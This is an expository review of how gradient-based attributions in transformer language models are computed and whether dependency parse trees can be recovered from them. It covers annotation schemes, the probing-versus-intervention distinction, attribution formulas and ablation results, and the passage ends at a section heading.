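# Recovering syntactic dependencies from gradient-based attributions in transformers

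## Syntactic dependencies and the transformer models in which they are sought

A transformer language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words, or pieces of words, based on the surrounding text. Its developers train it to predict words in ordinary text, without ever showing it a parse tree, the diagram in which linguists record how the words of a sentence depend on one another. The trained model still gets most of English grammar right. Because the network is a differentiable function, researchers can compute how strongly each word of a sentence affects what the model predicts at any other word. This gives a table with one number for each ordered pair of words. It raises the questions of whether the table contains the parse tree and, if a tree can be recovered from it, what that establishes about how the model works.

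### Heads, dependents and agreement

Dependency grammar describes a sentence as a set of links between individual words. Each link, or syntactic dependency, points from a head to a dependent, a word that modifies or completes the head. Each link also has a label for the relation, such as subject, object or determiner. One word, normally the main predicate, has no head and is the root. Every other word has exactly one head, and the links contain no cycles, so they form a tree.

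In "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", the verb is plural because its subject, "keys", is plural. The singular noun "cabinet" is closer to the verb but doesn't affect its form. Linguists call a noun like "cabinet", which comes between the subject and the verb and differs in number from the subject, an agreement attractor. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, used a nearly identical sentence to explain why agreement is a good test of grammatical structure in neural networks. Any number of words can separate a subject from its verb, so no fixed window of preceding words is sure to contain the subject. Making the verb agree with the most recent noun would produce "is" here.

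Most sentences contain no attractor. Linzen and colleagues trained a recurrent network, a design older than the transformer, to predict whether the upcoming verb in a Wikipedia sentence was singular or plural. A version given only the common nouns before the verb erred in just 4.2% of cases. When the last intervening noun was an attractor, that version's error rate rose to 46.4%, compared with about 6% for the network given every word. A correct verb form is therefore weak evidence that a model uses syntax unless an attractor comes between the subject and the verb.

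Transformers handle attractors fairly well. In *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) tested eleven transformers on sentences such as "The slogan on the poster was designed" and measured the verb's surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability. Grammatical verbs averaged 5.5 bits and ungrammatical ones 11.3, which corresponds to a more than fiftyfold difference in probability. But the plural attractor in "The slogan on the posters" made the wrong verb "were" 2.4 bits less surprising, and human readers show a similar effect.

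That trace changes during training. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, followed small models of 14 to 410 million parameters through successive checkpoints. The models first preferred the more frequent verb form, then the form that matched the noun just before the verb. This second preference made them worse on some attractor sentences, and they improved across the board only after that phase. In a checkpoint from the middle phase, the noun with the most influence on "are" would presumably be "cabinet", even though the two words have no direct syntactic dependency.

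### Two trees for one sentence

Linguists also disagree about which links to draw. *Left-corner Methods for Syntactic Modeling with Universal Structural Constraints* (2016) explains the main dispute using Arnold Zwicky's distinction between function heads and content heads. The function head of a phrase is the word that determines its syntactic role, and the content head is the word that contributes most to its meaning. In "to the cabinet", the function head is "to" and the content head is "cabinet".

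Universal Dependencies (UD), a collaborative project that publishes parsed text in many languages, gives priority to relations between content words and attaches function words to these heads as leaves. *Universal Dependencies v2* (2020) lists the scheme's 37 relation types. UD attaches function words this way to keep trees parallel across languages, since one language may use a preposition where another uses a case ending. It treats the copula, the linking verb "be", the same way. Under the rule in UD's *cop*, "honest" is the head of both "Bill" and "is" in the sentence "Bill is honest".

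The surface-syntactic variant, SUD, reverses most of this. *SUD or Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies* (Gerdes, Guillaume and colleagues, 2018) defines the head of a phrase as the word that determines where the phrase can occur. "Mary" cannot be the head of "to Mary", because "Mary slept" is grammatical and "To Mary slept" is not. By this reasoning, prepositions, auxiliaries, copulas and subordinating conjunctions become heads. Determiners such as "the" remain dependents, although a well-known rival analysis makes them heads too.

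Applied to the example sentence, the two schemes give these heads:

| Word | Head in UD | Head in SUD |
|---|---|---|
| The | keys (determiner) | keys (determiner) |
| keys | rusty (subject) | are (subject) |
| to | cabinet (case marker) | keys (dependent of a noun) |
| the | cabinet (determiner) | cabinet (determiner) |
| cabinet | keys (nominal modifier) | to (complement) |
| are | rusty (copula) | none: root |
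| rusty | none: root | are (complement) |

Only the two determiners have the same head in both schemes. Ignoring direction, four of the six links match, so a method that recovered the SUD tree perfectly would score 67% against the UD tree. The schemes differ on the relation that makes the sentence interesting, the one between "keys" and the verb that agrees with it. In SUD "keys" depends directly on "are", while in UD both words depend on "rusty". A model whose predictions at "are" respond strongly to "keys" therefore gets no credit for this under UD.

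Universal Dependencies' *Syntax* acknowledges that UD's treatment of function words conflicts with many versions of dependency grammar. UD's rule for copulas has also changed. The older guidelines, in Universal Dependencies' *Specific constructions*, treated "is" as the head of "he is in the garden", whereas the present rule makes "garden" the head.

This matters because studies of language models measure success against gold trees, which are assigned to sentences by annotators or by a parser trained on their work. Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, warned against mistaking such annotation for scientific fact. They trained probes, small models that predict a linguistic property from a network's internal vectors, to extract trees from two language models in 13 languages. For the transformer BERT, the extracted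 UD trees were up to four percentage points more accurate on average than the SUD trees, though in Basque and Turkish the SUD trees tended to be more accurate. *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax* (2022) reports the opposite for English, where one set of trees, obtained without training on parses, matched 59.0% of SUD links and 46.4% of UD links.

The results may conflict because only Kulmizev and colleagues' method could adapt to each scheme. They trained a separate probe for each one, so each probe could learn the conventions of its own gold trees, while the later work scored the same trees against both schemes. Gradient methods that involve no training cannot adapt either, and a difference of more than twelve points from the choice of scheme alone is large enough to change the conclusion about them.

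### Inside the model

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the architecture in full, and only a few parts of it are needed here. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words (subwords). In the models that Michaelov and Arnett studied, "admire" is one token and "admires" is two. Parse trees link whole words, so anyone who compares them with a model has to choose a way to combine the scores of subwords.

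The model replaces each token with an embedding, a learned vector of numbers, and a stack of layers then updates these vectors. The multilingual BERT that Kulmizev and colleagues probed has twelve layers and vectors of 768 numbers. A token's hidden state is the vector at its position after a given layer. The vector initially contains information about the token alone, and the layers add information about the rest of the sentence.

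Information crosses from one position to another only through attention. Each layer contains several attention heads, which have nothing to do with the heads of dependency grammar. For position $i$, an attention head computes attention weights $a_{ij}$, positive numbers that sum to one over the available positions $j$. It then adds to the hidden state at $i$ the weighted sum

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j W,$$

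where $x_j$ is the hidden state at position $j$ and $W$ is a learned matrix. A feed-forward block afterwards transforms each position separately. With many layers in a row, information about "keys" can reach the position of "are" in one step, or it can go to "cabinet" in an early layer and move on from there in a later one.

After the last layer, a matrix turns the hidden state into logits, one raw score $z_k$ for each token $k$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_m e^{z_m}$.

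The research often uses two kinds of transformer. A masked model such as BERT predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. A causal model such as GPT or Llama predicts each token from earlier tokens only, so the sum above stops at position $i$. ("Causal" refers to this left-to-right order, not to experiments on cause and effect.) In a causal model, "keys" can affect the prediction of "are" but "rusty" cannot, so about half of the table of influences is empty. In a masked model, every pair of different words can have a score in both directions.

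One can differentiate this entire chain of operations. A derivative is the rate at which an output changes as one input number changes: if the derivative is 3, raising the input by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03. An embedding supplies hundreds of input numbers at once, and the gradient is the list of derivatives for all of them. Let $f$ be the logit of "are" and $x$ the embedding of "keys". For a small change $\delta$ to that embedding,

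$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x) \cdot \delta.$$

A long gradient vector means that slight changes to "keys" can change the logit of "are" a lot. Ferrando and colleagues describe the gradient as the model's sensitivity to an input element. The approximation holds for small changes around the actual sentence, so it may not hold when "keys" is deleted.

### Decodable, routed, used

Saying that a model "has" a dependency between "keys" and "are" can mean three things. The dependency may be decodable, meaning that some procedure recovers it from numbers inside the model. It may be routed, meaning that information about "keys" reaches the position where the model predicts the verb. Or it may be used, meaning that altering that information would change the prediction. Researchers often move from one of these claims to another without new evidence.

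Decodability is the easiest of the three to show. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a hidden state can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of syntactic probe on each of 32 transformers and tested whether models with more accurate probes were also better at preferring grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. They found no significant relationship over the whole benchmark. When they checked single sentences, for instance whether the probe had found the subject–verb link in an agreement item, the probe and the model succeeded or failed together only 40–60% of the time.

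Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, found the same gap with a different construction. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one to leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John, the more distant noun. On sentences of the "promised" type, a probe recovered the right person from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model every time, while the model chose the right paraphrase in 58% of cases. The test had only 24 such items across three languages, and the probe's figure is the best over many layers and settings, which inflates it. Even so, the model got wrong ten items whose answers were in its hidden states.

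*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) traces information about singular and plural through the layers of BERT and finds that it reaches the place where the model uses it indirectly, through intermediate tokens. A single link in a parse tree may therefore correspond to several transfers between tokens, and a method that inspects one layer at a time could miss the link.

To show that a model uses syntactic information, researchers have to intervene in its computation. The same study of BERT removed number information from the hidden states and found that the model's agreement behaviour changed. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) examines Gemma 2B, a causal model, in more detail. One attention head adds a subject-number signal to the hidden state, and later neurons use this signal to make the matching verb form more likely. When the researchers changed the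 signal, the predicted verb flipped between singular and plural, in both English and Spanish. This is about the strongest evidence available, but it concerns one feature with two values and does not show that the model relies on a complete dependency tree.

A model can also use information that a probe has trouble recovering. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, changing certain positions flipped the answer even though a probe recovered little from them. In the final layer, a probe could recover the count from some positions, but changing them no longer affected the answer.

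The gradient concerns the prediction itself, so it is closer to evidence of use than a probe's accuracy is. But building a tree from gradient scores requires a further procedure, which is a form of decoding, so the tree does not fit any one claim exactly. A large score from "keys" to "are" shows that the prediction is sensitive to the word "keys", but not whether this is because "keys" is the subject or merely because it is a plural noun before the verb.

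### The state of the research

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) systematically reviews 337 articles on syntax in transformers that had appeared by the end of July 2025, with 3,074 separate results. The articles divide fairly evenly into probing studies, behavioural studies of a model's outputs, and mechanistic studies of components such as layers, attention heads and neurons. The 140 mechanistic articles use more than 80 distinct methods. Probing has become less common, with the number of probing studies on masked models falling from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after a prominent critique of the technique.

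Most of these articles found evidence of syntactic knowledge. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% recovered syntactic information, and 79% of the mechanistic articles found clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. Graichen and colleagues allow for some publication bias and still conclude that transformers encode a non-trivial amount of syntax, which seems right given the behavioural results. There is much less evidence about whether the models use this syntax, because only 19% of the work intervenes on the model and the rest is purely observational. The evidence is also narrow, with BERT alone accounting for 30% of the results, BERT and its variants for 58%, and 69% of the articles examining only English.

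## How gradients measure the influence of one token on another

The influence matrix has one number for each ordered pair of tokens. Differentiating a transformer gives millions of numbers for each pair, and gradient methods differ mainly in how they reduce these to one. The choice of reduction can change which word is measured as the strongest influence on another, and therefore which links appear in the resulting tree.

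### The Jacobian and the backward pass

Let $x_i$ be the embedding of token $i$, and let $y_j$ be the hidden state at position $j$ after the last layer, from which the model computes its logits there. Both are lists of $d$ numbers. The Jacobian

$$J_{i \to j} = \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}$$

is a $d \times d$ matrix containing the derivative of every number in $y_j$ with respect to every number in $x_i$. If the embedding changes by a small vector $\delta$, the output changes by about $J_{i \to j}\,\delta$. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, worked with Llama 3.2 3B, whose embeddings have 3,072 numbers. Each pair of tokens in that model has a Jacobian with about 9.4 million entries.

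Most questions about a prediction concern a single quantity, such as the logit of "are". That logit has the form $f_j = v \cdot y_j$, where $v$ is the row for "are" in the matrix that turns hidden states into logits. Its gradient with respect to the embedding of token $i$ is

$$g_{i \to j} = v^\top J_{i \to j}.$$

This is a vector-Jacobian product. It has only $d$ numbers and takes one backward pass through the network to compute, while the full Jacobian takes $d$ passes. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) builds a family of attribution scores on this product.

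A backward pass saves computation by the order in which it multiplies matrices. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a stack of layers is the product of the layers' own Jacobians. The backward pass starts with the vector $v$ at the top, multiplies it by the last layer's Jacobian, then by the Jacobian of the layer below, and so on, so it never multiplies two large matrices together. The result is a gradient for every input position, because all the embeddings fed into the same output.

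One backward pass from position $j$ therefore gives $g_{i \to j}$ for every token $i$ in the sentence. This fills one row of the influence matrix, if each row is a target position, so a sentence of $n$ tokens needs $n$ passes. Differentiating the sum of the outputs at all positions would take only one pass, but it would give each token's total influence on the sentence rather than its influence on each position. Each backward pass is fast. With parameter gradients turned off, since attribution doesn't need them, Liu and colleagues measured 0.027 seconds for the backward pass and 0.069 seconds for the forward pass on one translation prompt.

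In a causal model, each position depends only on itself and earlier positions, so $J_{i \to j}$ is exactly zero whenever token $i$ comes after position $j$, and the matrix is triangular. For the seven words of "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", 21 of the 42 entries between different words are therefore zero. Each pair of words has a score in only one direction, so we can't find the direction of a link by comparing scores both ways.

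Causal models also introduce an offset, since the hidden state at each position predicts the next token. The row for predicting "are" is therefore at the position of "cabinet", and it contains scores for the five words up to and including "cabinet" but not for "are" itself.

A masked model's input includes the word being predicted unless the researcher masks it, and a visible word may be the main influence on its own output. In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) replaced the verb with BERT's mask token when they studied agreement. Masking requires a separate copy of the sentence, and so a separate forward pass, for each target word, whereas a causal model needs one forward pass for all of them.

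### From a gradient to a score

The vector $g_{i \to j}$ still has $d$ numbers. The simplest score is its length, the gradient norm:

$$\text{score}_{i \to j} = \lVert g_{i \to j} \rVert_2.$$

In Liu and colleagues' interpretation of the gradient norm, changing the embedding of token $i$ by a small length $\varepsilon$ changes $f_j$ by at most $\varepsilon \lVert g_{i \to j} \rVert_2$, to first order. The norm therefore measures the largest effect over all directions in embedding space, including directions that lead to no actual word. It is never negative, so it doesn't distinguish a word that makes "are" more likely from one that makes it less likely.

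Gradient times input is the signed dot product $g_{i \to j} \cdot x_i$, which estimates how much $f_j$ would fall if the embedding of token $i$ shrank to zero, assuming the slope stays constant. The primer by Ferrando and colleagues describes multiplying by the input as turning sensitivity into an estimate of importance.

Gradient-based attribution covers several different scores. Suppose a token's embedding is $(1, 2)$ and the gradient is $(3, -2)$. The gradient norm is about 3.6. The dot product is $3 - 4 = -1$, so the token slightly lowers the output. Liu and colleagues multiply the vectors element by element and take the length of the result, $(3, -4)$, which is 5. Averaging the absolute values of those products instead gives 3.5. These last two scores lose the sign and are high even for a token whose effects largely cancel.

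The choice between gradient norm and gradient times input may matter little for finding the most important words. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà deleted the highest-scoring tokens from sentences in the agreement dataset of Linzen and colleagues and measured how far the probability of BERT's predicted verb number fell. The average drop was 0.284 when they ranked tokens by gradient norm, and 0.279 and 0.285 for two unsigned versions of gradient times input. But this test covers only one task, and it hardly measures the order of the weaker scores, which a dependency tree also depends on.

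### The choice of target

Every score so far depends on $f_j$, the quantity to differentiate. Researchers commonly use the logit or the probability of a word, and the two can give quite different rows. The log-probability of word $k$ is its logit minus a term that involves all the other logits, so its gradient is

$$\nabla \log p_k = \nabla z_k - \sum_m p_m \nabla z_m.$$

Suppose the model gives "are" a probability of 0.6 and "is" a probability of 0.3, and a small change to some word raises both logits at a rate of 2 and leaves all other logits unchanged. This might happen if the word only makes some form of "be" more likely. The derivative of the logit of "are" is 2, and the derivative of its log-probability is $2 - 0.9 \times 2 = 0.2$. The derivative of the difference between the two logits is zero, which is the right result if the goal is to find which word determines the verb's number.

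In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) subtract the average row of the output matrix from the target word's row, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For tasks that compare two words, they use the difference between the two words' logits.

Log-probability also has a drawback. As $p_k$ approaches 1, the two terms in the formula cancel and the whole row of scores shrinks towards zero, so a very predictable word would seem to depend on nothing. This does no harm to comparisons within a row, but it distorts comparisons across rows, which a tree-building algorithm may have to make.

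Liu and colleagues consider three targets, which correspond to three choices of the direction $v$. Their Semantic Scope uses the logit of a chosen word, and its score is the gradient norm defined above. Their Fisher Scope uses the whole distribution over the vocabulary. The natural measure of change in this distribution is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. The divergence is at its minimum of zero for the unaltered sentence, so its gradient is zero for every token and a first-order score can't distinguish between them.

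The Fisher Scope gets around this with the curvature of the divergence. If $U$ is the matrix that turns $y_j$ into logits and $p$ is the vector of probabilities, the curvature with respect to $y_j$ is

$$F = U^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\right)U.$$

The Fisher Scope sets $v$ to the leading eigenvector of $F$, the direction in which a small change to $y_j$ alters the distribution most. Because $F$ depends only on $U$ and the probabilities, the method still needs only one backward pass and, unlike the interaction scores described later, no second derivatives of the network. Over 1,000 passages, this one direction accounted for about 37% of the total sensitivity on average, and ten directions for about 65%. Yet when Liu and colleagues used 256 directions, the scores identified important tokens only marginally better.

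The Temperature Scope measures the model's confidence. Doubling the length of $y_j$ doubles all the logits, which makes the distribution more sharply peaked without changing how the candidate words rank. The target is therefore the length of $y_j$, and $v$ is $y_j$ divided by its length. If the relative sizes of the logits stay fixed, ranking tokens by this score gives the same order as ranking them by their effect on the entropy of the prediction.

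These targets might suit syntax better than the logit of the actual word. After "The keys to the cabinet are", the logit of "rusty" presumably reflects that keys rust, while the whole distribution reflects what kind of word can follow. This is a conjecture, since the evidence for the two scopes comes from ordinary text prediction, translation and number sequences.

The target can also be a hidden state, with no prediction involved. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, took the hidden state $e_j$ at position $j$ after a chosen layer and computed the share of it that each input token accounts for:

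$$c_{i,j} = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j / \partial x_i \rVert_2}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j / \partial x_k \rVert_2}.$$

The shares for one position add up to 1. They applied the formula to BERT on 408 examples with an average length of 58 tokens. A token's median share of its own hidden state was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6, and 10.7% after layer 12. An equal division among 58 tokens would give each less than 2%, so the original word remains prominent. But in the last two layers, about 30% of tokens were no longer the largest contributor at their own position.

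This is a problem for anyone who treats a hidden state as if it represented one word. A follow-up paper, *Telling BERT's full story* (2020), applied the same normalised gradient to single attention heads, tracing each head's output back both to the layer below and to the original words. It could then distinguish the position a head reads from the words whose information that position contains.

Brunner and colleagues also found that the nearest neighbours contributed most to a hidden state in the first, middle and last layers, although the share of distant words grew with depth. Many syntactic dependencies also join neighbouring words, so an influence matrix dominated by neighbours will recover a fair number of them whether or not the model represents syntax. Normalising puts all rows on the same scale, but it does not reduce the dominance of neighbours, and it hides whether a position is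 sensitive to its context at all.

### One attention step by hand

A single attention step shows why a gradient differs from an attention weight. Take one attention head at one position, reading from three tokens. Their attention weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the values they supply, which are single numbers here, are 1, 0 and −1. The output is

$$o = 0.7 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.6.$$

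Changing a token can affect the attention head's output by changing the token's value, its attention weight, or both. The head computes these weights by scoring each token and applying a softmax to the scores. For simplicity, we assume that raising a token's input by a small amount raises both its value and its score by the same amount.

The value path is easy. If token $k$ has weight $a_k$ and value $u_k$, then $\partial o / \partial u_k = a_k$, so the three derivatives are the attention weights themselves. For the attention path, *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) works out the derivative of the softmax, which gives

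$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_k} = a_k\,(u_k - o),$$

where $s_k$ is the score of token $k$. Attracting more attention to a token raises the output only if the token's value is above the current output. For the first token this is $0.7 \times (1 - 0.6) = 0.28$.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Value | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Derivative through the value | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
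| Derivative through the attention score | 0.28 | −0.12 | −0.16 |
| Total | 0.98 | 0.08 | −0.06 |

The three derivatives through the score add up to zero because the weights always sum to one, so any attention one token gains comes from the others. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) derives the same identity while separating the two paths, and the identity can be used to check the arithmetic.

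The total gradients differ from the attention weights. Token 2 has twice the attention weight of token 3, but their gradients are nearly equal in absolute value, and token 3's gradient is negative. Converting the absolute values to shares, as in the formula of Brunner and colleagues, gives token 1 a share of 87.5%, compared with its attention weight of 70%. A real head has another path, because the token at the target position also determines the query and so affects all three scores.

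The gradient through the attention path shrinks toward zero as a head puts nearly all its weight on one token. With weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 and the same values, the derivatives through the scores are about 0.03, −0.01 and −0.02. *Echo* (2026) proves that when one weight is exactly 1, the derivative of the head's output with respect to its query is zero. A head that attends almost entirely from "are" to its subject "keys" will therefore pass on a strong gradient for the content of "keys", but almost none for whatever made it attend to "keys" rather than "cabinet".

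### The frozen variant

Some methods deliberately leave out the attention path. Below, the frozen variant of a gradient holds three quantities constant at their values for the actual sentence: the attention weights, the divisor each normalisation layer uses to rescale a hidden state, and the slope of each activation function in the feed-forward blocks. This leaves only the value path within attention.

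Golden calls the Jacobian computed with frozen multipliers a detached Jacobian. The Swish activation, for example, multiplies its input $x$ by $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$. At $x = 2$ the multiplier is 0.88, and the frozen variant uses 0.88 as the slope, although the true derivative is 1.09. Once all the multipliers are fixed, the whole transformer is a linear function of its embeddings. Multiplying each token's detached Jacobian by its embedding and summing over tokens reproduced the output of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with a relative error of about one in a million in 32-bit arithmetic. The same calculation with the ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce the output.

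In the attention example, if the three inputs are themselves 1, 0 and −1, ordinary gradient times input gives scores of 0.98, 0 and 0.06. These sum to 1.04, but the output is 0.6. The frozen variant gives 0.7, 0 and −0.1, which sum to exactly 0.6, so its scores divide the output among the inputs. Gradients generally don't do this.

In exchange, the frozen variant loses the defining property of a gradient, which is that it predicts the effect of a small change. Really changing a word slightly would also shift the attention weights. Golden states explicitly that the reconstruction holds only for the given sentence, not for nearby inputs. Losing this property could be serious for syntax in particular. In the example sentence, the preposition "to" shows that "cabinet" is not the subject. If the model uses "to" only to direct attention away from "cabinet", the frozen variant gives "to" no credit.

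UNPACK, a method from Chen and colleagues, also holds the attention weights, the activations and the normalisation divisor at their values from the forward pass, but it uses no gradients. It starts from the target logit and passes credit backwards. At each attention head, it divides the credit equally between the values, the properties that drew attention to the attended tokens, and the state of the attending position. Credit therefore still reaches the words that shaped the attention weights, even though the weights themselves are fixed.

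Chen and colleagues' experiments give some idea of what the value path misses on its own. Two of the methods they compared, AttnLRP and its variant CP-LRP, use layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output score back through the layers by fixed rules. AttnLRP propagates the score through the attention weights, while CP-LRP treats the weights as constants. On 300 sentences, the researchers zeroed GPT-2 small's token embeddings one at a time, first from most to least relevant and then in reverse, and measured the area between the two probability curves. A larger area means a better ranking. CP-LRP scored 0.049, AttnLRP 0.066 and UNPACK 0.085, compared with roughly zero for a random order.

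A second, more telling test uses the prompt "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which GPT-2 completes with "Alice". Earlier intervention experiments had shown that the second "Bob" triggers heads that steer later heads away from copying "Bob", so it acts partly through the attention weights. When the target was the repeated name instead of the correct one, CP-LRP still gave the second occurrence 26.2% of the positive credit, compared with 2.1% for AttnLRP and 7.3% for UNPACK. Chen and colleagues point out that no ground truth exists for these percentages, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if CP-LRP, which holds the attention weights fixed, missed part of the suppression.

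### Saturation and integrated gradients

Gradients have a more general weakness that the frozen variant does not address. When a function saturates, its gradient can be close to zero even though the input has changed the output substantially. For example, $f(x) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(10x)$ rises from 0.5 at $x = 0$ to within 0.0001 of 1 at $x = 1$, a change of about 0.5. But its slope at $x = 1$ is only about 0.0005, so gradient times input is also about 0.0005.

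The same thing can happen in a sentence. In "These keys are", both "these" and "keys" are plural. If either word alone is enough to make the model nearly certain of "are", a slight change to one of them barely affects the verb's probability. Both words may then get low scores for that probability, and the problem gets worse as the grammatical evidence gets clearer.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, turned this into a formal requirement. If an input and a neutral baseline input differ in one feature and the model's outputs for them differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. Gradients fail this, and integrated gradients were their remedy. Choose a baseline input $x'$, move in a straight line from $x'$ to the actual input $x$, and average the gradient along the way:

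$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) observes that the plain gradient is the value at the end of this path, where $\alpha = 1$. Integrated gradients average over the whole path, so they also include the steep part of the curve. For the sigmoid with a baseline of 0, the integral is $f(1) - f(0)$, or about 0.5, which is the correct change. With several tokens, all the embeddings move along the path together, and the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

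Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. For example, suppose $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$, the baseline is zero for both features, and the actual input is $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. Integrated gradients attribute the entire change in output to $x_1$. A different rule, which averages over the orders in which the two features could be switched on, attributes half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers is somewhat subjective. The choice is difficult because the features produce the change jointly, and a separate score for each word cannot represent a joint effect.

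The first drawback of the method is the computation it requires. One approximates the integral with a sum over $m$ steps, each of which needs its own forward and backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, but they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. For the sigmoid, their formula, which samples each interval at its far end, gives 0.25 with 5 steps, 0.44 with 20 and 0.496 with 300. The scores should add up to a known total, so one can check for this error and add steps if needed. A complete influence matrix requires all of these steps for every row, so a sentence of 20 tokens needs 20 backward passes with plain gradients and 2,000 with 100 steps of integration.

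The second drawback is the need for a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the zero vector for text but admit that, unlike a black image, it isn't a valid input. They argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, prefer BERT's mask token to its padding token because a baseline should leave the model close to neutral. When the input was one token repeated 25 times, their model's output was 0.05 for the mask token and 0.80 for the padding token. GPT and similar causal models have no mask token, so Sinha Roy and Kundu use padding or zero instead.

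The path causes the most trouble because embeddings between a baseline and a word can lie far from every real word, and the model has never processed such embeddings. Sinha Roy and Kundu replace each point on the line with one near an actual word. With this change, masking the highest-scoring fifth of tokens lowered the output of a BERT sentiment classifier for film reviews by 0.191, compared with 0.145 for ordinary integrated gradients. But the change also weakens completeness, and on short reviews the scores for BERT missed the correct total by a median of 26%.

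In causal models, Liu and colleagues found that the gradients near the zero baseline were large and fell almost entirely on the first tokens. They attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of these models to direct attention to the earliest positions regardless of which words are there. In the middle of the path, the highest scores often went to function words such as "and". Because the gradients near the baseline were so large, they dominated the average. In a prompt where "Columbia" led the model to predict "liberal", the plain gradient picked out "Columbia", but integrated gradients obscured it. A tree built from such scores would probably attach too many words to the start of the sentence.

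### The scores compared by ablation

Liu and colleagues also tested the scores on six models. They took 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a story excerpt, and 1,000 German–English translation pairs. For each passage they replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and recorded the change in the log-probability of the correct word. A more negative number means the prediction depended more on the replaced tokens. The table shows the LAMBADA results.

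| Score | Llama-3.2 1B | Llama-3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma-3 1B | Gemma-3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | −0.26 | −0.23 | −0.35 | −0.29 | −0.42 | −0.29 |
| Integrated gradients | −1.19 | −0.69 | −1.71 | −1.39 | −0.69 | −1.50 |
| Gradient times input | −1.28 | −1.12 | −1.72 | −1.39 | −1.56 | −1.70 |
| Gradient norm (Semantic Scope) | −1.30 | −1.16 | −1.68 | −1.34 | −1.64 | −1.78 |
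| Temperature Scope | −1.32 | −1.17 | −1.86 | −1.55 | −1.66 | −1.78 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.32 | −1.17 | −1.77 | −1.41 | −1.67 | −1.81 |

The most important result is that all the gradient scores do far better than a random order. It shows that a purely local slope gives some information about the effect of removing a token entirely. Saturation is evidently not severe enough in these models to make gradients useless.

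Across both datasets, the better of the Fisher and Temperature Scopes significantly outperformed the better of integrated gradients and gradient times input in 10 of 12 comparisons, even though the test concerns the correct word and neither Scope uses it. The advantage is tiny on the Llama models, at most 0.055, but on LAMBADA with the Qwen models the Temperature Scope leads by about 0.15. Liu and colleagues chose the better method on each side using the same passages they then tested, which slightly favours the side with more candidates, so the small margins are weak evidence.

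Integrated gradients do poorly here, although they take twenty times as much computation as the plain gradient. On Llama-3.2 3B they achieve little more than half the plain gradient's effect, even though the test replaced tokens with the same zero vector that integrated gradients used as their baseline. They did better in only one of the 12 comparisons, on translation with Gemma-3 4B, and that lead disappeared when Liu and colleagues used a padding token instead of the zero vector. However, Liu and colleagues score each token by the length of its vector of integrated gradients instead of the vector's sum, so the scores lose their sign and no longer satisfy completeness.

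The results for BERT are the opposite. In the agreement test of Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, deleting the top tokens according to integrated gradients lowered the probability by 0.315, slightly more than the 0.284 for the gradient norm. They used 100 steps and BERT's mask token as the baseline. That token appeared throughout BERT's training, so the path at least started from a token the model was trained on, which may explain the difference. For causal models, the gradient norm does at least as well in most of these tests and takes less computation. Integrated gradients therefore seem worth the extra computation only in masked models, and even there the gain is modest.

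## Turning influence scores into a dependency tree and scoring it

A dependency tree for $n$ words has $n-1$ links, far fewer than the scores in an influence matrix. Researchers have to make several choices to turn the matrix into a tree, and each choice can change the result even if the model stays the same. The steps are much the same for gradients, masking and attention weights, but most of the evidence about these steps comes from studies of masking and attention.

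### Preparing the matrix

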